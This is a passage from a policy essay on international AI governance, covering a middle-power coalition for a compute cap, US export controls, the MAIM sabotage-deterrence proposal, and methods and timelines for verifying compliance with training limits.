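The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent each of the world's economic output and population. On rough current figures, the European Union and India together would exceed both thresholds. Members would not have to antagonise anyone before then, which addresses the problem in the five-state example, where a few states cannot impose a large enough penalty. After that, each new member is expected to increase the penalty for staying out. Eventually one superpower might join because doing so would badly weaken the other, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone.

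Some middle powers have more leverage than their size suggests. Chatham House, a British research institute, advises them to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, such as specialised chip fabrication. The Netherlands already is because of ASML, and South Korea because of its memory-chip makers. If both countries stopped deliveries, even American chip designers would soon run short. But American export rules can also cover equipment made abroad if it relies on American technology, so the dependence is mutual. Leicht agrees that the leverage is real but calls using it "economically suicidal", though he thinks governments might become desperate enough to try it if the next few years go badly for them.

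### Pressing the members one at a time

Critics of the proposal object that the United States could make an early exit attractive to one member, by offering it a trade deal or threatening its security guarantee, without having to fight the whole coalition. The five-state example shows how little pressure this could take. With penalties of 0.9 from each member, a state gets 5 by staying in the coalition of five and 4.4 by leaving. If an outside power lowers that state's payoff from staying by more than 0.6, it leaves. Another member then gains by leaving too, because it gets 3.3 outside and 3 inside, so pressure on one state reduces the coalition to three.

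Recent trade disputes suggest that governments do give way like this. In *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure*, Stephen Nagy blames the failure of Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada to coordinate against American tariff threats on the logic of the situation and the imbalance of power, not poor diplomacy. Kashdan, Kimura and Evans (2025) report in *White House Announces Multiple Trade Deals* that President Trump returned from a week in Asia in October 2025 with separate economic deals with Japan, South Korea, Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, observes that dealing with the tariffs threatening each of them has left countries little capacity to plan together.

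Some of the US trade deals could make it harder to form a coalition later. Simon Evenett, a trade scholar quoted by the socialist news site WSWS (2025), points to "poison pill" provisions in the agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia. The provisions refer to "essential US interests" without defining them, so Washington can decide which of its partners' other agreements threaten those interests. It could easily decide that an AI coalition that imposed sanctions on American companies does so.

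The proposal acknowledges that its first version did not deal with this pressure, and suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the example, if each member imposed a penalty of 2 instead of 0.9, a state that left the coalition of five would end with nothing, and the outside power would need to lower the payoff from membership by more than 5. But the remaining members would then have to punish a partner that had given in to threats, while facing the same threats themselves.

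Their main answer is that governments must be deeply convinced of the danger. A government would be hard to tempt with a trade deal if its leaders expected that, at best, an American superpower would absorb their country. Leicht doubts that such conviction can hold a politically mixed group together. He describes the plan as an all-in strategy with no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defects. He would rather have middle powers defend their own economies against AI's effects. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise advises them to build enough capacity and bargaining power to avoid subordination, without cutting valuable partnerships.

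Another objection is that American or Chinese leaders may accept enormous economic losses to reach superintelligence first if they believe it is two to five years away. The authors agree, and say that this is why the plan includes self-defence as well as sanctions. They also hope that sanctions would slow the superpowers' programmes long enough for middle powers to prepare a military deterrent. That hope is the weakest part of the proposal, because both superpowers have nuclear weapons and a government that cannot resist a tariff threat is unlikely to threaten their data centres.

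Trade offers one clear example of states that went on without their largest partner. The United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, before it took effect. The other eleven members suspended some provisions the United States had wanted and rebuilt the agreement as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership. Britain joined in 2024. Quah (2026) presents the agreement as a working model for cooperation without a leading power. Its members could continue because they give lower tariffs to one another and not to the United States.

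A compute cap lacks that advantage because outsiders also benefit from the safety it brings. Its members would have to add a benefit they can withhold. A has four times as many chips as C, D or E, so it could offer each of them computing time for medicine or weather forecasting and stop the supply if they left. The offer would be worth most to a state with few chips of its own and would do little to bring back B.

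## The case against relying on agreements with rivals

Neither free computing time nor lost chip sales will make B comply if it expects a forbidden training run to put it permanently ahead. Some critics conclude that A should never have relied on B's promise. They argue that if the parties can't tell whether a partner is complying, only honest parties will follow the agreement, and the others will gain an advantage over them.

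This argument holds even in the assurance game, where A should comply only if it thinks B is more likely than not to comply. The critics need only doubt that A can learn enough about a project run by B's army to be that confident, even if B is no more dishonest than other states. If A complies and B cheats, A gets 0, but A is sure to get at least 1 if it never relies on the agreement.

Some states would also find it harder to cheat than others. If A has a free press, independent courts and engineers who talk to reporters, its government would struggle to hide a forbidden training run. B, with a more closed government, might be able to hide one, so the same agreement would restrain A more than B.

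A is guaranteed a payoff of 1 only if it can survive a race. If A fears an accident more than defeat, it may do better to keep to the cap whatever B does. The critics therefore need a policy that is safer than an unlimited race. Some want A to keep a lead that B cannot close, while others want A to deter B by threatening to disable B's most dangerous projects.

### Keeping the lead

A state that is far enough ahead can give B's promises little weight. It denies B the best chips through export controls and develops its own models faster. It also guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a spy who copied them would give B the model without B needing the chips to train it.

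American governments of both parties have followed much of this policy. In January 2025 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, defended new chip rules as a way to keep the most advanced AI from "our foreign adversaries" (Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025)). Nvidia objected that the rules would squander America's technological advantage. Trump abandoned the rules but has made clear he doesn't want to share the American lead with China, VOA reports. At the September 2026 summit his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said Washington had taken export controls that concern national security "off the table" in the trade talks (The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026)).

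In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. His administration has therefore ruled out bargaining over the US lead, but not all cooperation.

Many analysts doubt that the United States and China could agree on much more than they did at the September summit. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a panel that its modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept a limit. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments from the Center for European Policy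 Analysis in Washington, is mostly as pessimistic. Kevin Allison expects at best a hotline, a working group or a framework for more talks, because the two governments mean different things by risk and Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. James Lewis says that none of China's earlier commitments has particularly come to fruition. Elly Rostoum recalls a deal from the mid-2010s in which both countries promised to stop hacking each other, and says that whatever force it had is almost gone.

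Both sides feature in the record of broken promises, though. In May 2025 the United States and China agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs, and within weeks each accused the other of violating the deal. Mint's *US-China talks continue. Export restrictions are the problem* describes a dispute over Chinese limits on rare earths and over American export controls, some of which Washington had imposed after the Geneva meeting. An American official could cite Geneva as proof that agreements with China fail, but a Chinese official could reply that the American effort to stay ahead helped to break this one.

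Emily Otto, another contributor to the Washington collection, thinks both governments would try frantically to stop an AI system that was improving itself beyond their control. She wants the United States to lead by example and ban its laboratories from fully automating their research. Unofficial talks give her some support. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that years of quiet meetings between experts led to the 2024 understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country had to give up a weapon under that understanding, and a compute cap would require much more of them.

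### What the chip controls cover now

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever the chips were going (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). These rules left Chinese developers free to rent such chips in many foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented computing could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

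The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November aims to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give companies from restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than a year to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer that stayed under the threshold could not train a leading model quickly. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, and formally cancels the rules that Raimondo had defended but Washington never enforced.

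Congress may tighten export controls further. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access* reports that three Republican committee chairmen want four more export-control bills included in the annual defence legislation. But Trump has suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

Like a treaty, these controls require checking whether the other side is obeying. The 750-chip threshold counts linked data centres together, so officials have to find out which ones share their work. An exporter has to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it. Inspectors would treat B's locked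 gate in much the same way.

The evidence of evasion is often ambiguous too. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that four Chinese companies had developed their latest models with Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. If he is right, the companies may have used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad before the new rule took effect, and the finished models don't show which they did.

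### How long a lead lasts

Export controls have an advantage over a treaty because they limit B's supply of chips whether or not B is honest. The restraint weakens as B learns to make its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 per cent. Market share doesn't measure quality, but Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks growing confidence in Chinese chips explains why Beijing complained less about the controls at the September summit.

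A country can also lose its lead without any chips crossing a border. The Trump administration accuses Chinese companies of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, because companies sell the answers to their customers. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did, so a temporary lead brings little reward. This argument is weaker if AI begins to improve itself quickly, since a few months' head start might then be decisive.

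B can also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then suspended these measures in a truce. An outsider that can cut off minerals has some power over how fast A builds data centres.

Finally, A has to know how large its lead is, so it needs good information about B's laboratories even though the policy frees it from trusting B's promises. If A thinks B is a year behind but the gap is really one month, A may lose its lead while it spends months testing a dangerous model. If A overestimates B's progress, it skips tests it had time to run. American officials made this kind of mistake in the late 1950s, when they feared a Soviet advantage in missiles that didn't exist.

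### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They worry that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They argue that rivals would rather risk a confrontation than accept either outcome, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. Since every state can foresee this, none has much to gain by seeking sole control.

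The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens action before the feared project is complete. The response could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide underground.

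Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, depends on what rivals can see. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state can hardly miss a nuclear attack, but that developers might spread training across many sites or conceal it. Even a visible data centre doesn't reveal how capable its models are. Poor visibility is also Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan at least includes inspections. That is a fair reason to prefer the plan to an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that a state could recognise the right moment to act.

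Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to set the threshold at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this threshold comes very late, and notes that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, but other researchers think it could take days or weeks.

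They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly useful, because a blackout is sudden and obvious, whereas two governments could disagree for months about whether a laboratory had automated its research.

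### Would the threat work?

B also has to believe that A would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney think A might be deterred too, since a cyberattack on American data centres could provoke a nuclear response. They note that governments regard AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will change once governments grasp the danger, and that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war. Norms may change, but current law gives their argument little support.

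Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged just 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected, and that a developer can restart training from a saved copy. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them, though MIRI admits the sample is small. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of detecting B's project in time and, if it does, a 70 per cent chance of sabotaging it successfully. The project then fails 49 per cent of the time, so B still has about an even chance of winning the race.

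Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND argue that such a threat may not deter B, because B would lose its programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was attacked. To change B's mind, A might have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence is useful even if B carries on. They argue that early, limited steps would push B towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection, and that B would reveal its intentions if it ignored them.

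But protecting AI projects could make the situation worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from obtaining models, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. A state that locks down its laboratories to protect its lead therefore undermines mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), even if the same officials support both policies.

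### Acting on a doubtful reading

The strange power reading in B shows what doubt does to deterrence. Let *p* be the chance that the site hides a project that threatens A, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, *L* A's loss if the project succeeds, and *W* the cost of sabotage to A, including the risk of war. If A looks only at its own expected losses, it gains by acting when

*psL* > *W*

In the earlier example, the chance of cheating after the reading was 31 per cent. If sabotage always worked, A would gain by acting whenever *L* was more than about 3.3 times *W*. A clean inspection lowered the chance to 10 per cent, so A would then gain only if *L* was more than 10 times *W*. A government that thought domination by B was 20 times as bad as the harm from sabotage would attack after the first reading, even if a clean inspection followed.

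A's threat is credible if A fears domination enough to risk war, but that fear also makes false alarms more dangerous, because A may act before it has good evidence. If A is mistaken, it might suspend chip sales under an agreement and could later resume them, whereas under MAIM it might destroy a data centre that posed no threat and give B a reason to strike back.

One way to reduce this danger is to make *L* smaller. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient, so that it could withstand a rival's advance without disrupting its own progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If A could survive B's success, it could wait for better evidence. Resilience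 requires less information about B than export controls or MAIM, but nobody knows whether a state could protect itself against superintelligence.

### Deterrence inside an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence and agreements can work together. They call inspections and agreed steps of escalation the "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, and they doubt that wary governments would accept a halt in AI development without the means to detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage could also push a reluctant state to admit inspectors.

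MIRI finds this last argument circular. A needs inspections to know whether B has crossed the threshold, but A is supposed to get those inspections by threatening to act when B crosses it. MIRI proposes moving the threshold to something outsiders can see sooner, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. A compute cap would count the same things, and MIRI's own draft agreement backs its limits with an article on protective action.

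In the five-state example, A could use sabotage as a last step, after the halt in chip sales described earlier. A would tell B in advance that it would disable the site only if inspectors proved a forbidden run and B refused to end it. The inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely, and the threat would give B a reason to allow them. B would also need to believe that A would leave B's data centres alone as long as B complied. Otherwise, B would see each inspection as a search for targets and would do better to hide its chips.

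## Whether cheating can be detected in time

Before A halts chip sales, lifts the cap or threatens sabotage, it needs to know whether B is cheating, and early enough to respond. Researchers have proposed many ways to detect cheating, but most of the technical ones are unbuilt or untested.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the options for verification. This working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers rules on projects that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. States would first declare, in confidence, which large clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale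 work, and that no large cluster is missing from the declaration.

A scheme is roughly as good as its weakest check. If inspectors find a hidden cluster only 40 per cent of the time, they can't expect to catch a determined cheat more often than that, even if their other checks work 90 per cent of the time. The power reading in B can only help show whether a known site is doing undeclared work, so A learns nothing from it about undeclared sites.

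### Chips, sensors and people

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, which they call layers. A state could in principle answer all four questions with any one of them, so using several would give it backups.

One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed test on encrypted data without either seeing the other's secrets. With these features, a chip could sign a record of the code and data that produced a model, which is the most direct evidence any layer offers. Chips could also block forbidden work, though whoever controlled the approvals would gain power over another country's computers.

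Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted some of them with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a major government. If the hardware itself were flawed, states might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate devices. They record a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, and inspectors compare the sample with the declared work. A tap could show whether a known cluster did only the work its owner declared. The strongest version requires redesigning the equipment that connects the chips, and nobody yet has a complete method for analysing the recordings.

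Another layer combines repeated calculations with physical sensors. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the training probably happened as described. Sensors on the servers measure power use or temperature, which shows whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. The reading in B is a crude version of this sensor check, with one meter for a whole site and no declared job to compare it with.

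Sensors also have a margin of error. If B owned 300,000 chips and inspectors could measure their total work to within 5 per cent, they could not tell whether the equivalent of 10,000 chips had been used for undeclared work. Taps and sensors alone would not be enough to detect undeclared sites, but tracking chips from the factory until their destruction could help.

The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes give employees a safe way to report a violation, ideally through regular meetings with inspectors. Inspectors can also interview staff who have not volunteered anything and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without B's cooperation, and C, D and E could rely partly on A and B to watch each other.

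Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and the one on Google's Gemini lists 1,254. Detection methods that rely on witnesses have long histories in other fields and need little new technology, but their reliability is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. AI may also take over some of these people's jobs, which would leave fewer witnesses.

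Satellite images, financial audits and visits during construction can add to this evidence. They may help inspectors find a suspicious building, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing.

### What could start now

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how long it would take to design and introduce each verification method. They rate feasibility as high if they know of no major technical obstacle, and as medium if the method needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

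| Method | What it can establish | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who says they own which chips, and where | High | Under 1 year |
| Visits to count chips | Whether the declared chips are there | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently share a large training run | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of gates and perimeters | Whether chips enter or leave | High | Under 2 years |
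| Power baselines | Whether a cluster is still doing work that inspectors have approved | High | Under 2 years |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | High | 2–4 years |
| Rerunning parts of declared work | Whether the work happened as described | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure devices attached to chips | What the chips are doing, or that they cannot do forbidden work | Medium | 2–5 years |

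The slow-connection method divides chips into groups of, say, 128. Chips within a group communicate quickly, but the links between groups are slow. Each group can still answer users' questions with an existing model, but training a large model normally requires far more traffic between groups. Inspectors can check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. The limits would need regular review because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

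A power baseline would have been useful in B. Inspectors with temporary access to the code would watch the site run approved work and record its pattern of power use. They could later compare a strange reading with that record, and would need to see the code again only if the pattern had changed.

Scher and Thiergart call their estimates preliminary and have low confidence in most of them. They also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No government is known to have started a programme on that scale, so the periods are better counted from a future decision to start one than from November 2024, when the paper appeared. Until the newer devices exist, states can often make up for their absence by granting more access. An inspector who can read the code does not need a special chip to learn what it does, but B would have to show a rival's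 inspector some of its most valuable secrets.

### What an alarm is worth

None of these methods would be perfect, so A would still have to decide how far to trust the results. In the earlier example, one honest site in five produced a strange reading. Suppose better instruments reduce that to one in ten and still raise an alarm in 80 per cent of cheating cases. Of 1,000 states in B's situation, 100 are cheating.

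| Evidence | Cheating cases | Honest cases | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One alarm | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two independent alarms | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| An alarm, then a clean second check | 16 | 81 | 16% |

After one alarm from a fairly good instrument, the odds that a state is cheating are close to even, because honest states are so much more common in this example that their false alarms outnumber the true ones. A second alarm is strong evidence of cheating only if it is independent of the first. If the failing cooling system that caused the first false alarm also triggers the second check half the time, 45 honest cases remain instead of 9, and the chance of cheating is only 59 per cent.

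The result also depends on how likely cheating was assumed to be before the alarm, which nobody can measure. If only 1 state in 100 were cheating, a state that set off a single alarm would have a 7 per cent chance of being a cheat. Two governments could therefore read the same inspection report and, in good faith, reach opposite conclusions because they started with different opinions of B.

### Which mistake costs more

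A can make two mistakes. It can act against an honest partner, or it can leave a cheat alone. Let *p* be the chance that B is cheating, *G* the harm that a response prevents if B is cheating, and *H* the harm it does if B is honest. The response is better than doing nothing when

*p* > *H*/(*G* + *H*)

The figures below are invented, but they show why one standard of proof can't suit every response.

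| Response | Harm prevented if B is cheating | Harm done if B is honest | Lowest *p* that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| A halt in chip sales | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Lifting the cap | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| Disabling the site | 40 | 400 | 91% |

After one alarm, A has good reason to carry out extra inspections and halt chip sales. A second alarm could also justify lifting the cap, but not attacking the site. If the second check is clean, only the extra inspections still make sense. The numbers depend on what A fears. If it fears an accident more than defeat, lifting the cap may prevent no harm, and then no amount of evidence would justify it.

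The stakes are lower if the alarm comes from E, which has few chips. If halting sales to E prevented harm of only 3, A would need to be 63 per cent sure that E was cheating, and one alarm would not be enough.

Baker and colleagues suggest a similar progression for ambiguous findings. Inspectors would ask for clarification, then concentrate their checks on the suspicious site or staff, and then request access the agreement does not normally give them. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the inquiry. The other parties could also impose a partial penalty, so that a state could not profit from a series of ambiguous violations.

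### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, missing weapons in Iraq

Governments have made both mistakes about weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

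In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year. Moscow blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but they had no right to visit the site and so could not check the Soviet account there. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

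The case also shows the risk of relying on witnesses, since even a large workforce doesn't guarantee a leak. Thousands of employees knew something about the Soviet programme, yet Western governments waited more than a decade for a senior insider to describe it. A treaty that gave inspectors regular contact with staff might have produced such an account sooner.

Governments misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes even with inspectors in the country. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned the following month and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding any of these programmes. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.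 After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of the kind the agencies had described, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in the early 1990s.

The evidence against Iraq looked stronger than it was because much of it was not independent. Reports of mobile biological laboratories depended largely on one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, whose story was false. Analysts also assumed that Iraq was hiding something when they interpreted ambiguous evidence, such as its purchases of aluminium tubes. In effect, they counted one alarm several times and gave the clean checks too little weight. They had reason to be cautious about clean checks, since inspectors had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. But even when a check sometimes misses cheating, a clean result should lower the estimated probability of cheating, as it does from 47 to 16 per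 cent in the example.

### The race between inspectors and builders

Even good evidence is of little use if it arrives after B has finished. Detection time includes the wait for the next check and the time inspectors need to interpret what they find. Breakout time depends mostly on what B already has. If B has chips but no data centre, it needs at least four months, which is the fastest construction time so far. For a gigawatt site, Finke puts the fastest planned build at 12 months, using data from the research group Epoch AI.

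Suppose each check finds any cheating under way, and inspectors then need two weeks to confirm it. With checks every three months, confirmation could come up to about 104 days after the cheating starts. Weekly checks would reduce that to 21 days.

| What B has at the start | Breakout time | Checks every three months | Weekly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips in a working data centre | 29 days | Possibly too late | In time |
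| 10,000 chips and no data centre | About 5 months | In time | In time |
| Plans for a gigawatt data centre | About 12 months | In time | In time |

Inspectors therefore have the least time at sites that already exist, where they also have the best access. Baker and colleagues estimate that most methods can work several times faster at several times the cost, so weekly checks would cost about 13 times as much as quarterly ones. Checking more often than weekly would add little if governments then spent days discussing the results. Slow detection also makes cheating harder to deter, as the earlier calculations on suspension showed.

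Switching off a cluster gives inspectors more time. If B shut down the suspicious site on day 10 of a 29-day run, the run would still need 19 more days when the inquiry ended, however long the inquiry took. If B was honest, it would lose two weeks of useful computing, which is a lot, but the others could compensate B for it.

The gigawatt site could power about 670,000 chips, at 15 megawatts for every 10,000. If all of them could work together efficiently, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten hours. Weekly checks would then be far too slow, so inspectors would have to find an undeclared site of this size during the year it takes to build.

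Building such a site doesn't breach a treaty that limits only training. A duty to register chips solves that problem. MIRI's draft agreement, as described in its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), would require states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. An unregistered data centre would then be a breach as soon as B installed the chips, even if it had trained nothing.

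To find such clusters, MIRI's draft would have states locate a very large share of existing AI chips when the agreement begins. It would also reward whistleblowers, set deadlines for inspections, and allow random inspections as well as challenge inspections, which are made at short notice at a site another party suspects. MIRI concludes that a secret training operation would be highly unlikely to escape notice, but nobody has tested these methods together against a government.

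### Why the target keeps shrinking

The limit of 16 chips is so low that, at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 50 years to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. It is this low because developers keep finding better algorithms, which produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

If the operations needed to train a model of a given capability fall to a third in a year, about 3,300 chips can do in 29 days what used to take 10,000. With all 10,000 chips, training takes under 10 days, so breakout time falls too. A model as capable as the forbidden one might also need only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would comply with the cap.

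MIRI's researchers used a threefold yearly improvement. That rate is close to estimates based on language models released up to 2023 and may now be too low. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that it was about fourfold. Because these estimates are uncertain, a range is more useful than a single number. The tenfold column below is a hypothetical case in which AI greatly speeds up research.

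| Years from now | Chips needed at threefold a year | At fourfold | At tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 630 | 100 |
| 3 | 370 | 160 | 10 |

The cluster falls to 16 chips in just under six years at the threefold rate, less than five at the fourfold rate, and less than three at the tenfold rate. Faster chips would shrink the cluster further.

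Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement can keep a particular AI ability out of reach forever. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced projects while societies prepare defences against what those projects make possible. States could gain more time by limiting chip production, or perhaps the large experiments that lead to better algorithms.

The shrinking size of the cluster that inspectors need to find also affects which methods are worth developing. The secure devices in Scher and Thiergart's list would take two to five years to introduce. At a threefold yearly improvement, the cluster would by then have shrunk from 10,000 chips to between about 1,100 and 40. Devices that report on individual chips could still be useful at that size, but sensors that measure a country's total computing to within 5 per cent would not be, and satellite images would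 be little help in finding a cluster that fits in an ordinary room. A register started now would cover chips while the clusters that matter are still large enough to find.

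## What a coalition achieves with a major AI state outside

A chip register covers only the states that keep one. If B leaves, A, C, D and E can still inspect one another closely, but B's chips, 30 per cent of the five states' total, will no longer be counted. Whether restraint by the remaining four is still worthwhile depends on how the efforts of separate states combine.

### Adding up, or only as good as the weakest

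The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the difference in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) with the example of a low-lying island. Each landowner builds a dike on one stretch of the coast, and the sea floods the whole island over the lowest dike, so making any other dike higher doesn't help. In the more familiar case, contributions to a common good add up, so each one helps whatever the others do.

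Barrett applied the distinction to treaties in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cuts in carbon dioxide add up, because avoiding a tonne of emissions does the same good in any country. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest effort. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and until then every other country had to guard against the disease coming back.

Suppose each of the five states contributes effort equal to its share of the chips, for a total of 100. If the result is the sum of these efforts, B's exit leaves 70 and E's leaves 90. If the result depends only on the weakest effort, either exit reduces it to zero, regardless of the state's share.

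AI agreements involve both kinds of effort, sometimes within one arrangement.

| Arrangement | How efforts combine | What the others lose if a state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Lessons add up, but a crisis channel needs both rivals | That state's reports, and any way to reassure it |
| Shared safety standards | Accident prevention adds up, but misuse depends on the laxest developer | Protection against people who use that state's models |
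| Chip controls | The leakiest supplier largely decides | Little if the state makes few chips, a great deal if it makes an essential part |
| Cap or ban on advanced training | Opinions differ | Anything from a proportionate share to everything |

A reporting system without B still covers 70 per cent of incidents if they occur in proportion to chips. Its reports can also help other laboratories, because a flaw in one laboratory's model may exist in its competitors' models too. But if AI agents from A break into a hospital in B, only B's government needs reassurance, and a report to C won't provide it. A group of willing states therefore can't replace the incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

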